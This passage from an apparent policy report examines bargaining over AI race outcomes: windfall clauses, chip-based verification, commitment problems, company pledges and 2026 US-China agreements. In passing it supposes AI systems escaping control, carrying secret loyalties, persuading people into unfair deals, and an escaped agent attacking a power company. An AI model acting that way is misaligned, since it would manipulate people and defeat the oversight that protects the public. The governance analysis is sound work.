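The range of possible deals shrinks as the winner becomes clear. Without a risk of disaster, the range falls from half of the total when the rivals are level to 9.5 percent when the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning, and to nothing when the result is certain. The risk of disaster, which made an equal split acceptable, also stops being a reason to deal once the leader has finished its system and survived. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that after one side has developed superintelligence, it will no longer have an incentive to share power.

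Limits on power inside a country will probably also be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit from AI. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain enormous power from AI, those people will probably do more to keep and extend it, and it may be too late to restrict them.

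Secrecy could end the chance of an agreement before the follower notices. Suppose a leader knows from an unreleased system that it has a 95 percent chance of winning, while the follower still believes the figure is 80 percent. The follower expects an even split of the gains from agreeing to give it a 20 percent share, but the leader will offer at most 9.75 percent. Both would still prefer a deal giving the follower between 4 and 9.75 percent to a race. But the follower may think the leader is bluffing and hold out until the leader no longer has a reason to offer anything.

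Negotiating new treaties and institutions can take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. Some people who could demand rules today will also lose their influence. AI researchers, for instance, can refuse to work for a reckless company, but that threat means little once AI does their work.

An agreement made after the race might not count as consent. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility of a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost any person or group into almost any deal. If the winner had one, its rivals' signatures would be weak evidence that they had agreed freely.

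Parties that agree on rules early know less about what they are regulating. Gabriel notes that people would choose different principles for different kinds of AI, and that it is too soon to say which kinds will exist. The uncertainty that makes agreement easier therefore also makes detailed rules harder to write. The parties could agree on general commitments now and decide in advance when stricter ones will begin. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest defining a sign that the intelligence explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Their main aim is to help people recognise what is happening, but the same sign could also trigger a treaty's stricter commitments.

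The opportunity to agree could also return. If a follower stole the leader's model or found a better method, and the leader's chance of winning fell from 95 to 80 percent, the range of deals would widen from 9.5 to 32 percent of the total. Evidence that the race was more dangerous than the leader had thought would also widen the range, even if the odds of winning stayed the same.

AI might make agreement easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreed terms, and forget everything else. AI inspectors could then check that both sides complied. These tools would help only if they arrived before the race was over, and the same progress that produces them could determine the winner.

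It may become clear which country will win before it is clear who within that country will, so Americans could still have a reason to agree on limits with one another after their government no longer saw any reason to make a deal with China.

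## Which rules would protect those who do not win?

People who lose the race may want both a share of the wealth that AI creates and control over their own affairs. A rule can secure the wealth and still leave them powerless. Suppose a country produces 2 percent of the world's output, and the winner makes the world economy 75 times larger and pays the country enough to make its people ten times richer. The country's share of world output falls to about 0.3 percent. Its people are much richer, but they have much less power to resist if the winner stops the payments or attaches conditions.

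### What does the winner owe the people it put at risk?

A project that might lose control of superintelligence puts everyone alive at risk. Bostrom and colleagues derive from this a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, even if no harm follows. Paying only after the harm would be useless if the harm had killed the victims or bankrupted whoever caused it.

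No company could afford to pay full compensation before its project succeeds. Suppose a project exposes eight billion people to a 1 percent chance of death, and a court values each life at $1 million. The project would owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion in total, which is about what the whole world produced in 2017. In practice, therefore, the principle gives people a claim on the gains. Bostrom and colleagues caution that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments.

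Very fast growth would let the winner give everyone a large income from a small share of output. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. Reaching that size takes about six doublings, or 140 years at 3 percent growth and 16 years at 30 percent. If the winner is that rich, whether it gives 1 percent or 10 percent matters much less than whether it gives anything. They therefore want a guaranteed minimum, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

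They apply this argument to aims that people oppose only because of the cost. Feeding poor people is such an aim, but a rival's independence may not be, since a winner that wants to dominate its rivals will object to their independence however little it costs. The low cost of generosity is therefore a better reason to expect the winner to make payments than to expect it to leave its rivals free.

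### The windfall clause

A company can promise a share of its gains before it knows whether it will have any. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a binding contract under which an AI company donates part of its profits if they become extremely large relative to the world economy. The rates work like income tax brackets:

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
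|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

When the paper was written, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to be above the bottom bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It donates:

- nothing from the first $268 billion
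- 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 percent of the profit. Divided among eight billion people, it comes to about $61 each per year. The money could do a great deal of good if it went to the poorest people, but it would not replace the wages of everyone who had lost a job to AI.

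Signing the pledge costs a company little while a windfall looks remote. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suppose that a company has a 1 percent chance of owing this sum every year from 2060. They estimate the expected cost in today's money at about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They report a discount rate of 10 percent a year, but at exactly that rate the cost is nearer $1 billion. For a company with a 20 percent chance of starting the same payments in five years, the expected cost would be about $600 billion. Waiting also makes the pledge harder to defend in court, because American judges assess a corporate donation by what directors could expect when they approved it.

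A signatory might try to book its profits in a subsidiary or sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of all subsidiaries, and the sale price would count as profit. It is harder to stop a company from spending its income on more data centres, so that it grows more powerful while reporting little profit. Basing the payments on the company's market value would catch some of this, though the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

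The clause also fits some winners badly. A government has no profits in the ordinary sense, so its pledge would need a different measure.

### How does a pledge change the race?

Bova and colleagues add a windfall pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that is ahead by D chooses a safety level of D/e, where e is enmity. The winner now gives away a share t of the prize. A further number, d, measures how much value the companies think a donation wastes, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge reduces enmity to

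e × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × d)

The losers now lose less, because part of the prize goes to causes they also value. With D = 0.2, e = 1 and d = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Expected value of the race to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.32 |
| 83% | 0% | 0.83 |

Giving away most of the prize benefits the leader because it makes the leader much more likely to survive and enjoy the rest. But the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues propose takes only about 10 percent of a $5 trillion profit, which barely changes the risk in this example. A pledge of that size would share wealth but do little to slow the race.

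Before anyone knows who leads, companies can gain by signing a pledge to donate winnings. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies with an enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize if d is no more than about 0.4. In more dangerous races, they would accept donations that they value even less. If the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, signing doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to one that hasn't signed, but a single company can block the pledge by refusing.

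Bova and colleagues also find that a company that learns it is ahead would usually rather keep the pledge than have none, though it might want to pledge less. They take this as evidence that the pledge is credible. But the finding covers only the period before the race ends. After a safe win, the leader has already benefited from a safer race and only has to pay what it pledged.

### Has any company signed?

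In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus whether one would do so by 2025. They gave it a 1 percent chance, and none did.

OpenAI once had a similar rule. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead holds ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts its stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion at the time, plus a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company has not said how many more, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI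 restructure*.

The blogger thezvi estimates in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the change moved hundreds of billions of dollars from the nonprofit to investors. Even so, the Foundation's 26 percent stake in a $5 trillion profit would come to $1.3 trillion, far more than the windfall clause would require. The Foundation might receive less, since OpenAI could reinvest its profits or issue shares that dilute the stake. The Foundation's board also decides who benefits, and nearly all its members sit on the company's board too. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that in March 2026 the Foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. That is less than 1 percent of its stake's 2025 value.

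IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their personal wealth to philanthropy. The pledge doesn't cover the company's profits, so outside investors would keep their full share.

### Sharing across borders

People outside the winner's country need a rule that covers them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests ways to share prosperity, including a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that the proposal does not specify where the fund's first money would come from, though Altman has separately suggested a 2.5 percent tax on companies above a certain valuation. The fund would be national, according to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint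 for superintelligence*, so it would pay Americans and exclude people in other countries.

Poor countries could need help even if the winner leaves them alone. Many have grown by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could close this route. One aim of sharing AI profits, according to *Democratising AI* (2023), is to keep the gap between leading and lagging nations from widening.

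The formula for dividing the money matters as much as the total. If the $488 billion were split equally among some 195 countries, each would get $2.5 billion, which is less than $2 per person in India and more than $6,000 per person in Iceland. Equal payments per person would avoid this, but a government that controls the payments could withhold them from its people. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest safeguards such as outside audits, elected decision-makers and a right to sue the fund's managers.

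Governments show little sign of setting up such a scheme soon. In October 2025, a Metaculus forecast on a question from AABoyles gave a 0.2 percent chance of a global mechanism for distributing AI's benefits before 2030.

Sharing the technology itself could give outsiders some power as well as wealth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A country with its own data centres could keep running AI after a quarrel with the winner, provided the winner could not switch off the chips or the models remotely. Sharing would shrink the leader's lead and raise the risk of theft. People in undemocratic countries would gain little directly.

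### Does sharing reward people who risked nothing?

Bystanders share the risk of developing superintelligence, though investors and engineers may object that they took the risk while everyone else waited to be paid. Investors can lose their money, but a failed superintelligence project could kill bystanders. The bystanders also helped to build the technology. *Democratising AI* points out that AI companies train their models on writing and art that people produced over centuries, and O'Keefe and colleagues add that the public paid for much of the basic research and the engineers' education.

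The objection about incentives is harder to dismiss. Under the windfall clause, a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, and the high rates apply only to profits that investors consider very unlikely. If the prospect of donating some profits made companies less eager to race, that might even be a benefit. But investors comparing two similar companies would prefer the one that had promised nothing, so the clause could put the more public-spirited company at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in non-voting shares, which would let the company offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. They concede that if the perverse incentives prove unavoidable, the clause may not be worth pursuing.

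A tax would bind every company in a country, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better overall. But their clause needs only the companies' consent, and it can send money abroad, where most of the people at risk live.

### Protecting states and individuals

A guarantee of sovereignty would forbid the winner to conquer other states, overthrow their governments or dictate their laws. It could leave the winner less safe, as well as with less territory. Bostrom and colleagues worry that AI could lead to a weapon so cheap and destructive that only drastic worldwide controls would stop it. The guarantee would probably need an exception for such weapons, and a winner that wanted a pretext to intervene could claim to have found one in another country. The winner could also comply with the wording of the guarantee and gain control by other means, such as making a country's economy depend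 on its AI.

The winner might also persuade a government to sign away its independence. Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating consent as valid only if the weaker side had a qualified AI adviser or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal. Neither safeguard would help much if the winner had built it.

Sovereignty also does not protect people whose own government oppresses them, so Bostrom and colleagues want each person to keep some inalienable rights, including a decent degree of control over their own life. Most states have accepted such rights in two United Nations covenants. But when Bostrom and colleagues wrote, China had not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States had not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

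Rights would take away some of the winner's control over the people it governs, so it might keep those rights in law while making them worthless. If the law gave votes to digital minds, for example, anyone who could afford enough copies could outvote the human population. As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues consider making a voter who creates a copy split the vote with it, so that copying brings no extra influence.

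### Claims to space

The first actor with superintelligence might be able to send self-replicating spacecraft to other stars and claim what they reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for early work on a legal framework for such claims. The leader would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit today, and even a limit that was generous to others would leave it with more than it could easily use. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 10^18 reachable stars. If a treaty reserved a tenth of them for people outside the winning country, that share would equal more than 12 million stars for every person now alive.

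The limit would be easy to break, because other countries could hardly watch or recall a spacecraft that had left years earlier. A reserved share would also be of little use to people who could not reach or defend it. Launch controls would be easier to enforce than rules about distant property, as long as other countries could still inspect the launch sites.

### Rules against control by a small group

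A treaty between states may not protect a country's own citizens from whoever controls its AI. The country needs a different rule for each of the three domestic dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified: exclusive access to the best systems, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and AI staff that obey one leader.

Shared access would let legislators, courts and independent agencies use AI about as capable as the president's or the developer's. It would also spread dangerous abilities to more people, so the developer would need to vet users and might still suffer more theft. A leader could evade the rule by sharing an older model, or by giving everyone the same model but keeping most of the computing power. The rule would therefore have to cover unreleased models and the hardware to run them.

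Audits for hidden loyalties would give independent experts access to a system, its training data and the records of who changed it. These audits would delay deployment and could expose trade secrets. An insider might retrain the system after the audit or design a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. Auditors would therefore have to check the version that an army or ministry runs, and recheck it after every update.

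The law could also limit whom AI systems obey. It could forbid placing any military or police system under one person's sole control, require several officials to approve changes to its instructions, and require it to refuse orders to attack a parliament or cancel an election. These rules would slow the response to an emergency. A head of state could easily evade a rule that only required systems to follow the law, because a compliant legislature could legalize a takeover one step at a time. A list of forbidden actions would be harder to evade, provided that the leader could not change the list alone.

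Whom each rule protects depends on who wins. The table assumes that the rule is still in force.

| Rule | If a company wins | If a government wins | If a small group tries to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall pledge | The people its fund pays | Nobody, unless the government made its own pledge | Recipients of the money, but not their freedom |
| Sovereignty guarantee | Other states, if the company's government enforces it | Other states | Other states, but not the group's own country |
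| Individual rights | Anyone who can take the company to court | Its citizens, and foreigners if the law covers them | Opponents, while courts still function |
| Limits on claims to space | Everyone outside the company | Everyone outside the country | Everyone outside the group |
| Shared access | Its government, customers and rivals | Legislators, courts and any allies included | Those resisting the takeover |
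| Audits for hidden loyalties | Buyers of its AI, including governments | Its citizens and officials | The institutions the group wants to control |
| Limits on whom AI obeys | The public, against its executives | Its citizens, but few foreigners | The whole country |

If an AI system escapes control, a pledge or treaty protects nobody, because the system never agreed to it. Audits might help before an escape, since a search for deliberately hidden loyalties could also uncover unintended aims. Limits on obedience would help only if developers could make a system follow them reliably.

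## Can the eventual winner be held to its promises?

A rule that limits the winner of an AI race protects people only if the winner still obeys it afterward. By then the winner has what it wanted from the bargain and may be too strong for anyone to punish. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state can make a promise sincerely and still have a strong incentive to break it once it grows stronger. Its rival knows this and may refuse a deal that would have been good for both.

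*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) identifies the inability to make binding promises as one reason states fight even when a settlement would leave them better off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces many such commitment failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would be an extreme case of such a shift.

### Why a deal between equals can fail

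Suppose two states, A and B, are equally strong today. If they race, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to win, so racing has an expected value of 40 for each. In the first stage, they can instead agree to develop AI carefully and split the prize, so that each gets 50. But A has more chips, and both know that under the agreement A will hold the technology at the end. In the second stage, A decides whether to hand over B's half.

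If A wins and B can still do damage worth 60, A keeps its promise to share. If B can do damage worth only 10, A keeps everything and has 90 left after the damage. B expects this and refuses to sign, so they race, and each expects 40 when both could have had 50 under the agreement.

A more modest promise doesn't rescue the deal. A will never hand over more than the damage it would suffer for refusing, which is 10, and B needs 40 to prefer signing. A could pay part of the price in advance, but only out of what it owns today. If it can spare 20, B gets 20 now and 10 later, which is still too little. In this example B signs only if

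payment in advance + damage B can still do later ≥ what B expects from racing

This is a simple version of Powell's argument that the bargain fails when power shifts by more than the rising side can compensate for beforehand. With AI, the future prize may be many times larger than anything a state owns today. A remedy has to raise one of the terms on the left or keep A from pulling so far ahead.

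Some concessions also make the problem worse. Fearon points out that a concession can itself give the recipient more power. His example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede islands that the Soviet Union wanted. The Finns had reason to fear that giving them up would make the next demand harder to resist. A leader that gives its rival advanced chips takes a similar risk, because the chips may help the rival win.

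### Checking what the chips are doing

States could agree to limit how they develop AI and then check each other's use of computing power. In *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a device that would make this possible, a small security processor sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor can confirm what the chip has computed without revealing everything about the computation. In a verification agreement, the device only reports, so a state could still break the rules, but the others would find out and stop limiting their own development.

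Both sides have to trust the device. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards, so China would be unlikely to accept an American design without verifying it. The rivals could design the device together and justify each choice to one another. Or each could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

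They would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If a state slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be over 99 percent with 5,000 altered devices, but less than 10 percent with 100. Sampling is much better at exposing a large secret data centre than a handful of altered chips, and one altered chip might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

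Older chips without the device are another gap, as are chips that a government claims to have lost. Newer chips could require an operating licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so missing ones would stop working when their licences expired.

### Rules that the chips enforce

The same device could block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that has not passed safety tests. In one arrangement Aarne and Petrie describe, every major state or bloc must sign any change to the rules with its own cryptographic key. Each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, so nobody can keep using an old one, but a majority can extend it if the parties can't agree on a replacement.

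To leave such an agreement, a government would have to defeat the device or make new chips without it, and either would probably take time. This makes the agreement closer to a real commitment than a treaty that a president can leave just by announcing it.

The rules are hard to write, however, because a chip can measure the size of a training run but can't easily determine whether somebody will use the result to design a vaccine or a weapon. A hidden flaw in the device would be worse, because a state that found one could unlock its own chips while everyone else's stayed locked, and then refuse to sign the update that would let the others respond.

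### Which agreement tempts the first cheat least?

Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds of agreement by asking how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1 and the value of winning the race be W. If somebody cheats, both sides race, with a risk r of catastrophe, and the first to cheat wins with probability p. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

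W × (1 − r) × p < 1

The table gives the highest chance of winning that a cheat could have before cheating pays.

| Value of winning, if sharing is worth 1 | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Where the figure is below 50 percent, the agreement fails even if cheating brings no head start. Aarne and Petrie use a value of 1.5 and a risk of 10 percent, so the agreement holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. (They also write that no head start makes cheating worthwhile if the risk is above 1/W. By their own inequality it should be 1 − 1/W, which is 33 percent in this case instead of 67.)

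Aarne and Petrie conclude that the agreement that only verifies would probably hold better than the one with built-in rules. If one side cheats, the other can use its own chips to race as soon as it notices, so p stays close to 50 percent. With built-in rules, a side that has secretly learned to defeat the device keeps its head start until its rival catches up. Rules that prevent the first step would be safer if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, because no response would be fast enough. They think it is not plausible at present that such a short period could be decisive.

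Under the verification agreement, both sides keep large numbers of chips that they could immediately use for forbidden work, so if the agreement breaks down, the race that follows could be very fast.

The 74 percent figure assumes that losing to a rival is worth nothing. If losing is instead worth half as much as sharing, the highest tolerable chance of winning falls to 61 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their assumption about losing may make agreements look too stable. They also choose 1.5 for W as a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put W between 2 and 10, and would often cheat.

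Getting the leader to sign is also difficult. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race, and the same value of 1.5, would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 percent. The follower could make the agreement more attractive by offering concessions.

Once a state has won the race safely, p is 1 and r is 0, so the inequality becomes W < 1. The winner then keeps the agreement only if it prefers sharing to having everything, or if someone can still penalize it for breaking the agreement.

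### Paying in instalments, and holding something back

States that distrust each other can exchange concessions in small steps. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 5 to each side, while cheating brings a single gain of 12 and ends the cooperation. Cheating makes no sense with ten rounds left, when cooperating is worth 50, but it is the better choice with two left, when cooperating is worth only 10. If both sides know which round is last, each expects the other to cheat near the end and wants to cheat first, so cooperation may never begin. Small steps therefore work best when the end is distant or uncertain. As one side approaches victory, the end becomes both close and predictable.

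The weaker side could also hold something the winner wants, such as shares in the winning company or Patell and Guest's deposit of chips in a third country. Where the assets are matters more than who owns them on paper. If a foreign government owned a fifth of an American AI company, American courts and legislators would decide what that fifth was worth. Western governments could freeze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 because the money was in their own financial systems. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine anyway, so even a very large deposit may not sway a sufficiently determined government.

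Control over scarce inputs gives a follower more lasting leverage. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that states could deliberately keep it that way. A winner would then need supplies from its rivals to build more data centres, though its existing chips would keep running unless their licences also expired. The strongest version is a mutual veto, in which each bloc can shut down much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to let a lagging state demand that the leader slow down or share its technology.

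The United States and China already use inputs this way, without any agreement about AI. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China threatened countermeasures. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China had earlier suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a suspension due to expire that month.

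But using such leverage gives the other side a reason to escape it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. A country that had replaced foreign chips would be much harder to hold to a promise.

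### Could an AI system enforce the treaty?

An AI system could in principle hold the winner to a treaty after everyone else had become too weak to do so. Both states would train it together, ensure that neither could change it alone, and put it in charge of systems the winner could not do without. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small version of this, in which the owners of military drones can prove they have trained the drones to refuse offensive missions. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report, partly because it is hard to say which strikes on an enemy's territory count as defence.

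A larger version would resemble the most limited of Bostrom's singletons, a machine that only enforces a few background conditions. To build it, developers would have to make an AI follow a treaty reliably in situations they had not foreseen, which they can't yet do. The machine would also have to withstand attempts by the winner's own AI to get around it. If it misread the treaty, people might be unable to correct it.

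### What would survive a decisive lead?

| Remedy | What it needs | After a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of computing use | Trusted devices and a rival able to respond | Reveals a breach that nobody can punish |
| Rules built into chips | No secret flaw and no supply of unrestricted chips | Holds until the winner breaks or replaces the devices |
| Step-by-step concessions | Many valuable steps still to come | Fails |
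| Shares or assets held by others | A winner that still wants them | Fades as the winner grows richer |
| Control of inputs or chip licences | A winner that cannot make substitutes | Lasts as long as the winner needs to replace them |
| AI that enforces a treaty | Reliable AI that no party can alter alone | Could last, if the parties install it before anyone wins |

Most of these remedies rely on a rival that can still hurt the winner, so they work only before the lead becomes decisive. Rules built into chips and control of inputs might last somewhat longer, perhaps for the few years it takes to build chip factories, unless the winner's AI found a faster way. That time could still be valuable, because the winner might develop habits, pass laws and form alliances that it would later be reluctant to abandon, although nothing would force it to keep them.

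The safest course for the weaker side is therefore to prevent a decisive lead. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a sovereignty guarantee, under which the leader may pull ahead but promises not to threaten anyone, and a balance-of-power guarantee, which limits how far ahead it can get. States could cap the size of models or data centres, require leaders to share access to their best systems, or move all frontier development into a joint project. Caps on hardware would not fully prevent a lead, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and the state with more chips can run more AI researchers to find them.

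A leader would much prefer to promise respect for sovereignty, because it could then keep its advantage. But that promise covers only the dangers people can foresee. When an unexpected weapon becomes possible years later, the follower may be too weak to insist on a new rule. The follower would do better to use its bargaining power early, while the leader still has reason to fear a refusal.

### What have the companies promised?

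OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would remove much of the pressure on the leader, since OpenAI would no longer be trying to overtake it.

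However, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safe enough, shares its values and is close to success. It could answer no to any of these and never act on the clause. OpenAI also promises in the Charter to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid unduly concentrating power, but the Charter gives outsiders no means to enforce this. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in the autumn of 2026, each with new models and reports of progress towards automated AI research.

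Anthropic's pause pledge had a clearer trigger, but the company changed the pledge. In its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

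The change is reasonable in one respect, because in Gan's model of three racing companies, one company slowing down lowers the risk only modestly while the others keep going. But if every company adopted Anthropic's new condition, none would pause in a close race, since none would have a significant lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, close races are the most dangerous. The revision also came while Anthropic still had strong rivals, customers and regulators to worry about. OpenAI likewise removed the cap on its investors' profits long before it had any extraordinary profits to share. If companies rewrite promises at this stage, outsiders have little reason to expect a company that has already won to keep its promises more reliably.

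The promises of September 2026 are more modest and easier to check. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding the evaluators. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to a report by the Indian news agency ANI that month.

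The evaluators could help sustain restraint only if they were free to warn a company's rivals that it was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that companies may resist this. The companies also invite the evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Amodei and Altman agreed that the pace of development should be slower, but neither gave a figure that an evaluator could hold them to.

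### What have governments put in writing?

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text has been published. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to set common standards.

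The accord is not a law and provides for no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so a rival has no sure way to learn that a company has broken the rules. The accord therefore does little to reduce the advantage of breaking them first. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could give the auditors' findings to a public authority and set penalties, but the government would still need enough power over a winning company to collect them.

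The United States and China have put less in writing than they have said in speeches. AI guardrails and H200 chips were on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but The Next Web described his remarks to reporters afterwards as more of a procedural signal than a policy announcement. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. After the September summit in Washington, the governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

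An incident channel could be useful even between bitter rivals. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build, and a government that was cheating would have no reason to use it.

The claims made after the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November went further. Bessent, describing the agreement on military AI to CNBC, first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower category. Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", although he had rejected global regulation at the summit.

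China's official account of the meeting is vaguer. According to a report from the state news agency Xinhua, carried by Global Times, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't mention a specific agreement on military decisions. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV reported on the talks. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what would count as a major military action.

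Even a precise agreement on military decisions would not affect the race. Bessent presented the two as separate matters and said of the race that "we must stay ahead". Trump said at his press conference that "whoever wins SI wins." A Chinese official who believed him would want guarantees that would still hold after an American victory, and the two governments have announced none.

The present understanding also depends heavily on two people. According to NDTV, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office, and the president when transformative AI arrives may not have made Xi any promises.

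## Have states agreed on rules before they knew who would gain?

States have several times written rules for a technology or a territory before they knew who would profit from it. In *The politics of international regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1989) asked why states set up lasting rules for some shared problems but not for others that look similar. One of his hypotheses was that negotiators agree more easily when they can't tell how the rules will affect them later. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, calls this a "veil of uncertainty". Like the constitution-makers in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, Young's negotiators know who they are but can't predict how the rules will affect their interests over time.

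Negotiators may be unsure how much a prize is worth, who will get it, or both. In the AI race, many governments expect an enormous prize but don't know who will win it. The earlier cases of nuclear weapons, Antarctica, space and the deep seabed show how states behaved under different combinations of these uncertainties.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it proposed an international plan for giving them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the plan to a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. The United States would hand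 over its bombs and factories in stages.

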